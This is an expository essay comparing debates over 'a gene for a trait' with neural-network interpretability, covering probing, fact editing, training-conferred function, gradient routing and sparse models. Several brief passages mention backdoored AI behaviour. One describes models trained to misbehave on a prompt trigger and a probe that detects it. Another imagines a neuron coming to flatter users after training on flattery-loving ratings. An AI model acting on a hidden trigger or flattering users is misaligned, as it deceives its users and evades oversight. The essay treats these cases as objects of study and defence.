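A blueprint has a separate part for each part of the building, but an autoencoder's list need not have a number for the mane or the legs, because each number may affect the whole picture. Mitchell and Cheney illustrate this with a drawing that the biologist Conrad Waddington published in 1957. A ball, which stands for a cell, rolls down a landscape into one of several valleys, which stand for types of cell. A second drawing shows the landscape from below as a sheet that ropes pull into shape, with each rope tied to pegs that stand for genes. One peg pulls on several places, and several pegs pull on each place, so the pegs together determine where the valleys are and no single peg corresponds to a valley.

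If everything is so entangled, it may seem puzzling that breeders can change one trait without changing the rest. Suppose that two genes, with a and b copies of certain alleles, affect an animal's legs and ears as follows, in centimetres:

leg length = 50 + a + b

ear length = 10 + a − b

Each gene affects both traits, so neither is the gene for legs or the gene for ears. But a breeder who raises a and b by 1 each makes the legs 2 cm longer and leaves the ears unchanged. Mitchell and Cheney suggest that large sets of variants often combine like this, so that a trait corresponds to a direction in the space of possible genomes. They expect separate directions to evolve where different features of the environment have varied independently.

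The analogy is loose in part, because an autoencoder has a finished decoder before it receives the list, while an embryo has to use the same genome to build new decoders as it grows. Mitchell and Cheney also leave open how much of development results from physics alone, and what counts as a number in the list. Their main idea survives these doubts, and it is compatible with Godfrey-Smith's claim, which is about a rule that translates one sequence into another. Mitchell and Cheney are describing a compressed store from which development can rebuild an organism. An animal whose genes were protein samples could have much the same network of genes regulating one another, and so much the same generative model, without any genetic code. If Mitchell and Cheney are right, the whole genome encodes the whole organism, but it doesn't follow that any part of the genome encodes any part of the organism.

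The sum a + b predicts the length of the legs, but it is also not a message in Wheeler's sense, because nothing in the animal has to compute or read it.

### When an activation represents something

In a neural network, later layers do read such sums. They take weighted combinations of the activations that earlier layers produce, so Wheeler's producer and consumer are both present. The arrangement resembles the genetic code in other ways. In the example of three topics in two neurons, any set of directions would have worked equally well, provided the later part of the network used matching weights. The link between a triplet and an amino acid is arbitrary in much the same way, and the later weights correspond to the transfer RNAs. And if a network has one direction for "blue" and another for "square", it can add them to represent a blue square. Activations therefore have a better claim to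 represent features than genes have to code for traits.

The strength of the claim that one component encodes one trait depends on what "represent" means. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word. In the loosest sense, common in machine learning, any internal state that carries information about something represents it. This definition is convenient for mathematics, but it also implies that a person's heart rate represents how excited they are.

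The loose sense also doesn't allow for mistakes. Baker and colleagues imagine someone wearing glasses that flip the image entering the eyes, who reaches left for an object on the right. That person's visual system carries as much information about where things are as anyone else's. We can call its state wrong only by considering how the person uses that state to guide the hand. Similarly, a neuron that is active for cats and for foxes in dim photographs carries accurate information about whether the picture shows "a cat or a dimly lit fox". But if later layers respond to the neuron by captioning the picture "a cat", its activation for a fox is a mistake.

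Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns these ideas into three criteria. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. Harding imagines a model that wrongly labels "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, and a researcher who suggests that the model misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if some state of the model represents parts of speech and can misrepresent them.

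Each criterion suggests an experiment, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) explain in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. To test for information, researchers train a probe to predict the part of speech from the activations. To test for use, they remove that information and check whether the model judges sentences less accurately. To test for misrepresentation, they replace the information for a noun with the information for a verb. The model should then treat the noun as a verb in a predictable way. A neuron that only supplies a constant would fail the first test, and a super weight's enormous effect would not help it pass.

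Philosophers still disagree about what counts as a representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops misrepresentation as a requirement, arguing that representing something correctly or incorrectly does not by itself explain why a system succeeds or fails. It also objects that Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time, which makes it harder to say that a model represents something in general. Philosophers agree more that the system must use the representation. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) holds that a state that shares a great deal of information with something in the environment still does not represent it unless the system's operations on the state are sensitive to what the state is about. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports that philosophers have applied the same requirement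 to claims that a model *believes* something, and that some treat belief as a matter of degree.

Williams and colleagues also distinguish two things that interpretability researchers call a "feature". The vehicle is the part of the network that does the representing, such as a neuron or a direction. The content is what it represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A claim that one component encodes one trait can be wrong about either. Researchers may have the right direction but describe its content too broadly, or describe the content well but mistake one of several vehicles for the only one.

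Even if a gene's message did extend to traits, it would be an instruction, so if the trait failed to appear, the instruction would not have been carried out. The activation for "waltzes" is more like a description, which can be false. Networks may contain both instructions and descriptions. In the circuit that names state capitals, the "Texas" neurons seem to describe the subject of the question, while the "say a capital" neurons are closer to an instruction about the answer.

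### What a probe can read and what a model uses

In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested whether BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, uses the information that a probe can extract from it. They trained a simple probe to predict a property of each word, such as its part of speech, from the model's activations, and then removed the directions the probe used. They trained a new probe on what was left, removed its directions too, and repeated this until such probes could no longer predict the property. Then they ran the rest of the model on the altered activations. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

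Probes could predict quite well where phrases begin and end, but removing this information barely affected BERT's ability to predict words. Removing detailed information about parts of speech did far more damage. Across the properties tested, a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much BERT's word predictions depended on the information. Hu and colleagues cite a similar result from human vision. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of those patterns predict how people categorise the object.

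The experiment gives better evidence than a probe alone about whether the model uses a property. But according to Williams and colleagues, Harding argues that this method of removal can't distinguish the property being studied from others correlated with it. For example, nouns tend to be longer and rarer than prepositions, so the directions that predict part of speech may also carry information about length and rarity, and the model may have needed that information instead.

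A failed probe is also only weak evidence that information is absent. The signals leaving the eye contain all the visual information a person has about what an object is, but a weighted sum of them will not identify the object, because the brain has to process them further first. Baker and colleagues distinguish information that is present from information in a usable format. Whether a format is usable depends on what reads it, and the later layers of a network can compute much more than a weighted sum.

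A monitor can rely on a signal that a probe finds even if the signal plays no part in producing the model's behaviour, just as a doctor can use a fever to detect an infection. Barez and colleagues describe models that researchers trained to behave badly when a trigger appeared in the prompt. A simple probe on the activations could separate triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly.

### Where a language model stores a fact

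The prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" does not contain the word "Paris", so the model's weights must somehow supply it. In 2021 Mor Geva and colleagues suggested how. Some layers of a transformer, called feed-forward layers, consist of neurons that each read the running total h and then add something to it:

contribution of one neuron = σ(k · h) v

where k is the list of the neuron's input weights, v is the list of its output weights, and σ is the function that bends the response. Geva and colleagues compared this to a memory in which k is the key and v is the stored value. If h matches a key for the Eiffel Tower, the neuron adds a value that makes "Paris" more likely.

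In 2022 Damai Dai and colleagues looked for neurons in BERT tied to particular facts. They gave the model several differently worded sentences that expressed the same fact, with the answer missing, and scored how much each neuron contributed to the right answer. They called the neurons that scored highly across many wordings the "knowledge neurons" for that fact. They found about four per fact on average, but they had adjusted their cut-off to give between two and five. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. So the neurons affected the answer, but most of the right answer's probability remained, on average, without them.

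The same year, Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). They first located facts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added random noise to the numbers representing the words "Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then patched in activations from the normal run one place at a time to see which ones restored it. Among feed-forward layers, the middle ones had the largest effect when patched at the last piece of the subject's name.

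ROME then edits one of those layers. Let W be the table of the layer's output weights, and let k now stand for the activations of its neurons when the subject is the Eiffel Tower, so that the layer normally outputs Wk. Let v\* be an output that would make the model answer "Rome". The simplest edit that produces it is

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk) kᵀ / (k · k)

where kᵀ is k written as a row. One can check that W′k = v\*. For another subject with activations q, the output changes by (v\* − Wk) multiplied by (k · q)/(k · k). That is zero if q is perpendicular to k, and a tenth of the full change if the ratio is 0.1. ROME uses a refined version that disturbs common inputs less. It worked well enough that the edited model would also place the Eiffel Tower in Rome when the prompt had a different wording.

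Many readers took this as proof that the fact had been in that layer. Even if it was, the edit is no evidence that it was in a few neurons. In GPT-2 XL, the main model Meng and colleagues edited, W contains about 10 million weights, and the formula changes nearly all of them slightly.

In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether the place that causal tracing identifies is the best place to edit. For many facts, they measured the tracing effect at each layer of a language model, then edited the layer and recorded how well the edit worked. The tracing results were almost no help in choosing which layer to edit. Some layers were better for editing than others, whatever the fact, and edits often worked in layers where tracing had found no sign of the fact.

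The best place to intervene on an outcome need not be where its cause lies. The gene-editing treatment for sickle-cell disease and the restricted diet for phenylketonuria both work without correcting the mutation. Similarly, the layers of a transformer share a running total, so a later layer can add enough of "Rome" to outweigh "Paris", wherever "Paris" came from. Hase and colleagues' result therefore shows that a successful edit is poor evidence about where the fact was, not that causal tracing identifies the wrong place.

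Jingcheng Niu and colleagues went further in 2024 and questioned whether these methods find knowledge at all. They used the same methods to edit how models handle grammar, such as the agreement between "this" or "these" and the noun that follows. Because the methods work equally well on grammar, their success with facts can't be evidence of a special store for facts. Niu and colleagues also tested the edits more strictly. A model edited to give Rome as the capital of Canada should also complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada", and it should give the same answer when a synonym replaces a word in the question. The edits often failed these tests. Niu and colleagues conclude that the weights store complex patterns of text that do not amount to knowledge, and that explaining how models recall facts requires looking beyond the feed-forward layers.

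The reversed-sentence test may be too strict. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often could not answer questions that required "B is A". If a model learns the two directions separately, an edit to one should not change the other. But this defence weakens the original claim, because the stored unit would be a one-way association between phrases rather than a fact about Canada.

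Weights could still represent facts by Harding's criteria, with some adjustment. They carry information about the text the model learned from rather than about the prompt, since they stay the same for every prompt. The model uses them, and they can be wrong if the text was. So there is a reasonable case that the weights as a whole represent the location of the Eiffel Tower. To say the same of four neurons, one would want every use of the fact to depend on them, including answers about which country the tower is in or how to reach it from Berlin. Roi Cohen and colleagues found in 2023 that standard editing methods often failed to change facts that followed from the edited one.

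Researchers have continued to edit feed-forward layers while claiming less about what they contain. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues describe locating a fact as a standard first step in editing, but warn that a model can hold the same information in many places and that a component with a strong effect may be only a small part of the mechanism. The two "Texas" neurons in the circuit for state capitals are an example.

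Newer editing methods also treat the weights as storage shared by many facts. MEMIT, from 2023, spreads each change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once. AlphaEdit, from 2025, removes from each edit the part that would alter the layer's output for a large sample of other inputs, a precaution there would be little need for if each fact had its own neurons. In the formula for ROME, removing that part is like replacing k in the row kᵀ with its component perpendicular to the activations for those inputs, and rescaling the result.

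## Function: what a part was selected or trained to do

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but only the pumping is its function. The usual explanation is that animals whose hearts pumped well left more descendants, while the sound made no difference. The same reasoning gives the most demanding meaning of "a gene for a trait", in which the gene must contribute to the trait and must have been selected because it did.

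### Four conditions for a "gene for"

Kaplan and Pigliucci start from a definition of function that Godfrey-Smith proposed in 1994. A part's functions are those of its effects that explain why natural selection has kept it in the recent past. A gene is then for a trait only if selection has recently kept the gene because of its effect on that trait. Ideally, they would want to know four things before making such a claim:

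1. that the gene is statistically associated with the trait;
2. the most important biochemical and developmental steps from the gene to the trait;
3. that natural selection probably acted on the trait in the species' recent history;
4. that this selection could explain why the species still has the gene.

Kaplan and Pigliucci's main human example is FY-0, a gene variant that leaves red blood cells without a certain surface protein. *Plasmodium vivax*, one of the parasites that cause malaria, uses this protein to enter the cells. FY-0 is almost absent from populations with no history of malaria, but about 87% of people in sub-Saharan Africa have it. Kaplan and Pigliucci find it natural to say that FY-0 is for partial resistance to malaria. They make even this claim tentatively, because the case meets only the minimum requirements.

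Later evidence has strengthened the case that FY-0 was selected for, but has not proved that malaria was the reason. In 2017 Kimberly McManus and colleagues estimated from patterns in African DNA that FY-0 began to spread under strong selection roughly 40,000 years ago. *P. vivax* usually causes a milder disease than the other main malaria parasite, so the strength of this selection is somewhat puzzling.

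The conditions rule out Dawkins's gene for reading. Dawkins counts the usual allele as a gene for reading because the alternative allele causes dyslexia. But writing is only a few thousand years old, and until recently most people could not read, so selection is very unlikely to have kept the usual allele because it helped people read. The alternative allele is not *for* dyslexia either. Kaplan and Pigliucci compare it to an ocean current that erodes a beach. We might understand exactly how the current removes the sand and still have no reason to think the current is for erosion.

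In other cases, the conditions allow a claim that the difference-making account rules out. A gene can be for a trait even if everyone has the same version of the gene. The histone genes explain no differences between living animals, but they can still be for packing DNA, because selection removes mutations that prevent this.

A gene with several effects can have just one function. In places with malaria, selection keeps the sickle-cell allele despite the anaemia it causes, because having one copy protects people against malaria. Kaplan and Pigliucci would therefore consider calling it a gene for malaria resistance, but not a gene for anaemia.

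### Functions that change, and functions nobody can test

Because these functions depend on recent history, a gene can lose one without changing, and nobody could detect the loss by examining the gene alone. Alleles that cause cystic fibrosis in people with two copies may protect people with one copy against typhoid fever. If so, their function was once to protect against typhoid. Typhoid has not been a major cause of death in most Western populations for some time, so Kaplan and Pigliucci think the alleles probably no longer have a function there. If typhoid became a serious threat again, the same alleles could regain their function.

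Even a well-studied gene may not have one clear function. The *phyB* gene in thale cress makes a protein that responds to the ratio of red to far-red light. Neighbouring plants absorb red light and reflect far-red, so a low ratio is an early sign of competition. The plant then grows taller, branches less and flowers sooner.

The most obvious function of *phyB* is to detect the ratio of red to far-red light, but detecting it is useless unless the plant responds. Counting everything that changes when the gene is faulty would include side effects, such as changes in leaf production that probably come from slower growth. Kaplan and Pigliucci conclude that one can place the gene's function at any point along the path from light to flowering.

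A more serious objection is that Kaplan and Pigliucci's conditions make most "gene for" claims about humans untestable. Biologists trace the path from gene to trait by disabling genes, swapping alleles and raising organisms in different environments, and they can't do these things with people. Kaplan and Pigliucci concede that we may never be confident of having found a gene for any reasonably complex human trait. They reply that researchers can still report associations, and that asking for more than an association directs attention to how genes gain and lose functions.

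The reply is fair, because wanting to make a claim about history does not make it easier to support. But a doctor can assess a patient's risk without knowing why an allele spread, and needs only the weaker claim about differences.

### Whether training confers functions

Gradient descent changes each weight in the direction that lowers the error, so a weight's effect on the error helps explain its value. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that this parallels natural selection closely enough for the trained weights to encode the functions the model was selected to perform. In the philosopher Nicholas Shea's broader theory of function, learning from feedback can give a part a function, just as natural selection can. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) applies this theory to language models and identifies training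 as the natural place to look for such a process.

One objection to assigning functions to trained weights is that training has no population of competing variants. An allele becomes common when its carriers leave more descendants than carriers of the alternatives, but a training run usually has only one network. Trained weights therefore cannot meet Kaplan and Pigliucci's definition as it stands. This seems a weak reason to deny them any function. A pianist's practice also changes one brain without any competing copies, and it would be odd to say that the resulting connections have no function. Gradient descent also compares alternatives, since the slope it follows gives the change in error if a weight were slightly larger and all the others stayed the same.

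It is harder to argue that a weight has *one* function, because every weight answers to every training example. For a batch of N examples with errors L₁ to L_N, the update is

w ← w − (η/N) · (∂L₁/∂w + … + ∂L_N/∂w)

Suppose a batch of 100 texts includes 10 about chess. Each chess text pushes a certain weight up by 5 units, and each of the other 90 pushes it down by 0.5. The total change is 50 − 45 = 5, so the weight rises. If the other texts had each pushed it down by 0.6, it would have fallen. The weight's value reflects the combined effect of all the texts, even though each chess text has a much larger effect than any of the other 90.

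Many training runs also include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. A weight then stays large only if the examples keep pushing it away from zero. Once it settles, the two forces balance:

λw = −(1/N) · (∂L₁/∂w + … + ∂L_N/∂w)

where λ is the strength of the decay. The right-hand side is the average push from the examples that maintain the weight, which makes it the nearest thing in a network to selection keeping a gene. If the weight would shrink to almost nothing without the chess texts, and would barely change without any other topic, chess is a good candidate for its function.

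Researchers have begun to trace such histories. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) estimates which training texts shaped a chosen component, such as an induction head (an attention head that helps a model continue a sequence it has seen before). The method estimates how the component would have changed if a text had counted for slightly more in training. Anyone with enough computing power can check the estimate by retraining the model without those texts. Nobody can rerun human evolution without malaria, so claims about function may eventually be easier to test in networks than in people.

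We would still need to decide how to describe the function. OpenAI's sentiment neuron arose in a network trained only to predict text. Its function could be to track whether a customer liked the product, or just to track wording that tends to be followed by more text in the same tone. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) discusses whether training can give a model functions directed at the world beyond the text. It reports that the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière seem to doubt that learning to predict text is enough.

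Later training may add new functions. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) compares this to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once children started playing with it. Suppose a neuron first helps a model predict flattering replies in novels. If developers then train the model on ratings from users who enjoy flattery, the same neuron may acquire the function of flattering users. Its function, like that of the cystic fibrosis alleles, would then depend on how far back one looks.

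Training therefore does seem to confer functions in Shea's sense, but it gives no reason to expect that each part will have only one.

### The same trait in different places

Evolution often gives existing genes new functions. Kaplan and Pigliucci discuss what the biologist V. Louise Roth calls "genetic piracy", in which a gene comes to control the development of a structure it did not previously affect. In Roth's example, flies with a faulty *eyeless* gene can be selectively bred until they have eyes again. The original mutation is still there, but the eyes now depend on variants of other genes.

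The DNA behind a trait can also change while the trait stays the same. *From genotypes to organisms* (Manrubia, Cuesta and colleagues, 2020) reviews models of how genotypes produce phenotypes, in which huge numbers of genotypes often produce the same phenotype, such as the folded shape of an RNA molecule. Many of these genotypes form a neutral network, connected by single mutations that don't affect survival or reproduction. A population can drift through the network for generations without any visible change.

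In an artificial network, the location of an ability is partly arbitrary. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, together with all their connections, leaves the network's output the same for every input. Both arrangements therefore have the same error, so minimizing error does not determine which one training produces.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) tested whether every training run produces the same neurons in a different order. They used five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting points, and recorded the neurons' activations on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each other model whose activations correlated most with its own, regardless of position. They averaged these correlations, subtracted the correlation they got with random mixtures of neurons,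 and called the neuron universal if the difference was above 0.5.

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in a medium-sized model, or just over 1%, were universal. In a smaller version of GPT-2, about 4% were. The universal neurons were often easy to interpret. Some responded to a particular letter of the alphabet, others to a comma just before the current word or to places in Canada. Many had near-duplicates in the same model. This may be because some of them were useful earlier in training but no longer are, which would make them rather like genes that have lost their function.

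A later study, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), found that universal neurons appear early in training, that over 80% of them remain universal at later stages, and that removing them makes the model's predictions noticeably worse.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary, and models with low overlap between their neurons can still have learned the same things. In the example of three topics in two neurons, turning all the directions by 30 degrees changed what each neuron responded to without changing what the network could do. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared four training runs and found that the models' large-scale structure was very similar, although one region, which handles spacing characters, developed differently in some runs. Training seems to reproduce abilities and broad organisation much more reliably than the roles of individual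 neurons.

### Whether genes can point to a learned concept

If nobody can predict where a concept will form, it is hard to build anything in advance that depends on finding it. In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued that the same problem limits what the human genome can specify. A developer who wants an AI to value trees cannot write a program before training that will locate the concept of a tree in the trained network. Turner argued that the genome likewise cannot specify a circuit that detects when a person is thinking about death and makes the person afraid. The concept of death forms years after the genome has laid out the brain, in a place that depends on what the person has learned.

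The genome could still wire a crude detector for cute faces directly to cells in the eye, because those cells are in a predictable place. Turner inferred that genes influence our values mostly through simple circuits like this one and through the way the brain learns.

One reply is that learned concepts might form in roughly the same place in everyone. Turner anticipated this and pointed out that the brains of people blind from birth are organised very differently, so a circuit wired to the usual location for the concept of a person would miss it. But in 2020 N. Apurva Ratan Murty and colleagues asked people blind from birth to feel 3D-printed faces and other objects, and the faces produced a stronger response than the other objects in much the same part of the brain that responds to faces in sighted people. Some categories may therefore have more predictable locations than Turner supposed,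 though a face is much simpler to detect than a thought about death.

Other critics replied that the genome does not need an exact location. A newly hatched chick follows the first suitable moving object it sees, which is normally its mother. A crude detector only has to work briefly, until the chick learns what its mother looks like and the learned representation takes over. As one would expect from a crude detector, chicks will also follow a person or a moving box.

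A third reply is that animals evolved systems for regulating hunger and mating long before they evolved large brains, so the genome could connect learning to the bodily signals these systems already produce. Turner agreed that this adds uncertainty, but did not see how it would help the genome specify love of one's family.

In both the reply about chicks and the reply about bodily signals, the genome works through a stand-in for the concept, so the remaining disagreement is largely about how much a stand-in can achieve. Even if Turner is right, a gene could be *for* a fear of death in Kaplan and Pigliucci's sense, because selection could have kept the gene for making its carriers more afraid of dying, however indirectly. But the more steps there are between the gene and the fear, the harder it would be to meet their second condition, which is to know those steps.

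Gradient descent avoids this difficulty because backpropagation computes gradients through whatever the network has already learned. Training can therefore link a concept to a behaviour without anyone knowing where the network represents the concept, but it leaves no record of where it made the link.

### When evolution produces modules

Parts correspond most closely to traits in a modular system, where the parts form groups with many connections within each group and few between groups. In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon simulated the evolution of electronic circuits with four inputs. The circuits had to check whether exactly one of the first two inputs was 1, do the same for the other two, and combine the answers. The circuits that evolved under a fixed task were not modular, but when the task switched every 20 generations between combining the answers with "and" and with "or", the circuits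 evolved a separate module for each pair of inputs.

Modules helped because a few mutations could change how the circuit combined the results of the two checks without changing the checks themselves. But for a fixed task, non-modular circuits are usually more efficient, and modular circuits lost their structure once the task stopped changing.

Modules can also evolve because selection penalizes connections. In 2013 Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson evolved small networks and found that they became more modular under such a penalty and adapted faster to new tasks. In *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (2026), Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman report, though only on small tasks, that a similar penalty during gradient descent made networks more modular and easier to interpret with only a slight loss of performance.

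### Gradient routing

Developers can also decide in advance where a network will learn something. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, let each training example change only certain parts of the network. In its simplest form, the method multiplies each slope by a mask m:

w ← w − η · m(x) · ∂L/∂w

where m(x) is 1 if example x is allowed to change the weight and 0 if it is not. Cloud and colleagues actually apply the mask to the activations of a few layers, which blocks the slopes that would pass back through them.

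Researchers used routing to make a small network, trained to compress and rebuild pictures of handwritten digits, encode the digits 0 to 4 in one half of its middle layer and 5 to 9 in the other. They also trained a language model so that, in 13 of its layers, whatever it learned from predicting the word "California" could pass through only one number in the running total. After training, adding to that number made the model write about California. The number had also become linked to words that the researchers had not routed there, including "Oregon" and "Sacramento".

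Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Once a part of the network is useful for the routed examples, it also helps with related ones, so less error remains to make other parts learn the same thing. Absorption is helpful when developers can label only some of the relevant text. It also gives the part a broader function than the one they labelled.

In a test on a larger model, the researchers routed 20 words connected with viruses, such as "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Removing these neurons raised the model's error more on ordinary web text (by 1.94) than on biology texts relevant to weapons (by 1.69), so the neurons clearly did much besides virology.

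The researchers then trained the damaged model briefly on ordinary text, and after that on two of the biology texts to see whether the knowledge would return. Error ended 0.03 above its original level on ordinary text and 0.18 above it on biology. The model had recovered most of what it lost, but less of the virology. In a separate test on children's stories, routing made the model worse at the stories it was supposed to keep, and its performance on them fell further as more text was routed.

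Later versions have reduced this drawback. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia, and let articles labelled as biology change only a reserved set of neurons and attention heads. Deleting these removed much of the model's knowledge of biology but left most of its other knowledge. Training took about 6% more computing to reach the same level of general knowledge. Restoring the deleted knowledge took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 13 million when a standard method was used to suppress the knowledge after training. In a separate experiment with models of 8 to 64 million weights, less of the routed knowledge leaked into the rest of the network as the models got larger.

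Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, give a model a removable module for each of several subjects. They score the model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to match its performance. On a set of children's stories, their model scored 0.94 on general material and 0.95 on the topics whose modules were switched on. It scored 0.61 on a topic, such as stories about deadlines, when that topic's module was switched off.

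That is a large drop, but 0.61 is still well above zero. A model trained without any of the stories labelled as being about deadlines still scored 0.65, presumably because most of the skills needed to write one can be learned from other stories. Removing the module removes what the model learned specifically from that topic, and the rest of the ability stays in the shared part of the network. The method also worked with subjects such as virology and cybersecurity, and in models of up to five billion weights.

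Two papers from October 2026 extend the approach. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* routes unwanted behaviours, rather than subjects, into small sets of weights added to already trained models of up to 32 billion weights. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* moves hazardous knowledge into certain experts in a model made of many. Only those experts can learn from hazardous text, and the model cannot use them on ordinary text. The other experts' hazardous knowledge then fades because their training no longer maintains it.

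The evidence for a routed module's function is unusually strong, because its developers know which training examples they allowed to change it. They don't have to reconstruct its history, as Kaplan and Pigliucci would for a gene.

### Networks with few connections

Developers can instead limit the connections and let training determine which part does what. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on computer code. After every training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

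One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single marks from double ones, and an attention head carries this information to the end of the text. But the circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so they may do other things as well. Only some of these components kept the same meaning across all the training text.

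Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict a mistake. The model decides how many brackets to close at the end of a list by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. If so, a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. Very long lists did cause this mistake, both in that model and in ordinary models of similar ability. A successful prediction like this is much better evidence of what a part does than the effect of removing it.

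Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many of the non-zero weights in sparse models make sense individually, far more than in ordinary models. But Gao and colleagues report that in the circuits for harder tasks, a concept is often spread over several parts that also do other work.

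Another design makes the model use concepts that its developers have named. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) presents Steerling, a language model with more than 100,000 named concepts. A survey of such designs, *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), lists several that perform about as well as ordinary models. Some of these designs also have a side channel for information that the named concepts don't capture, so the model may use information without passing it through a named concept.

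### Localised hardware

Seet and colleagues propose changing the hardware. They argue that today's chips encourage tangled networks because they quickly move huge amounts of information between distant parts. If communication were slow and limited, designers would have to make each part do more by itself and interact less with others. They compare such designs to statistical models that add up a separate contribution from each input. These models are easy to interpret because, as Lewontin argued, one can say how much each cause contributes when effects add. They work well on small tables of data but poorly on images and language, where combinations of inputs matter more.

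Seet and colleagues report no experiment testing their proposal, so nobody knows how much performance localised hardware would lose. They hope it would remain competitive on smaller datasets, but several of the technologies they consider, such as computing with moving molecules, are still speculative. Their best evidence that localised hardware can be powerful is the human brain. They acknowledge that the brain is not easy to interpret either, although doctors can change a patient's behaviour by stimulating one small region.

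## Values and character traits in language models

A value or character trait is a disposition, a tendency to act in certain ways across many situations, including new ones. An honest assistant should report its own mistakes, decline to praise a bad poem and admit when it doesn't know an answer, although these situations have little in common on the surface. This makes a disposition harder to trace to one component than a grammatical rule or a fact about the Eiffel Tower. Psychiatric geneticists have the same difficulty with conditions such as depression, and Kenneth Kendler's criteria for calling a gene "a gene for" a disorder apply just as well to a neuron or direction "for" a value.

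### Kendler's five tests

In *A Gene for*, Kendler proposes five tests for the claim that X is a gene for Y:

1. Strength of association: people with the variant are much more likely to have the trait.
2. Specificity: the gene affects no other trait, and no other gene affects this one.
3. Independence of circumstances: the effect does not require a particular environment or particular versions of other genes.
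4. Causal closeness: the path from the gene to the trait is short or well understood.
5. Right level of explanation: Y is the most informative description of what the gene affects.

Kendler measures strength by the odds ratio. If an outcome has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p). The odds ratio compares people who have the variant (p₁) with people who don't (p₀):

odds ratio = [p₁/(1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀/(1 − p₀)]

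If a disorder normally affects 1% of people, an odds ratio of 1.3 means that 1.3% of those with the variant have it, and an odds ratio of 100 means that about 50% do. Kendler uses 100 as the benchmark for a Mendelian gene, although a perfect association has an infinite odds ratio. Heavy smoking has an odds ratio of about 20 for one type of lung cancer, and severely stressful events have one of about 12 for the onset of major depression. In the ten pooled analyses of psychiatric disorders that Kendler reviewed, the odds ratios for single genes ranged from 1.07 to 1.57, with a median of about 1.30. Some of these figures were probably too high, since much larger studies later undercut the evidence for many of the candidate genes of that period.

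The gene for Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder, satisfies the first three tests about as well as any human gene could. Except for a few people with a borderline form of the mutation, anyone who has one copy of the mutated gene and lives long enough will develop the disease, whatever their diet or upbringing. Nobody develops it without the mutation. The results of the last two tests are less clear-cut, because biologists still debate exactly how the altered protein kills nerve cells. But they know which protein it is and how the mutation changes it, and no broader trait describes the gene's effect better than the disease itself.

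Kendler explains causal closeness with a jumbo jet. If someone removes a short length of hydraulic cable between the cockpit and the wing flaps, the plane cannot take off, yet few people would call the part "a cable for flying", because too many steps separate it from the flight. To illustrate the level of explanation, Kendler imagines a gene that gives people perfect pitch, and supposes that these people especially enjoy Mozart. Calling it a gene for liking Mozart would be poor science, because it probably affects the enjoyment of Haydn and Brahms too, and "perfect pitch" explains all of these effects.

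Kendler concludes, "with varying degrees of confidence", that psychiatric genes fail all five tests. The evidence was strongest on the first test and thin on how genes' effects depend on circumstances. Kendler also points out that the environment can be the more specific cause. Nobody calls bereavement "an environment for depression", even though in one of Kendler's own studies the death of a parent during childhood raised the risk of major depression but not of the other disorders examined.

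### Traits found through role-play

Researchers usually look for a character trait in a language model by asking the model to act it out. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the best-known method, persona vectors, in 2025. Another language model takes a short description of a trait, such as a tendency to flatter, and writes pairs of opposite instructions ("flatter the user", "be frank with the user") and a set of questions. The model being studied answers the questions under both kinds of instruction, and the persona vector is the difference between its average activations under each.

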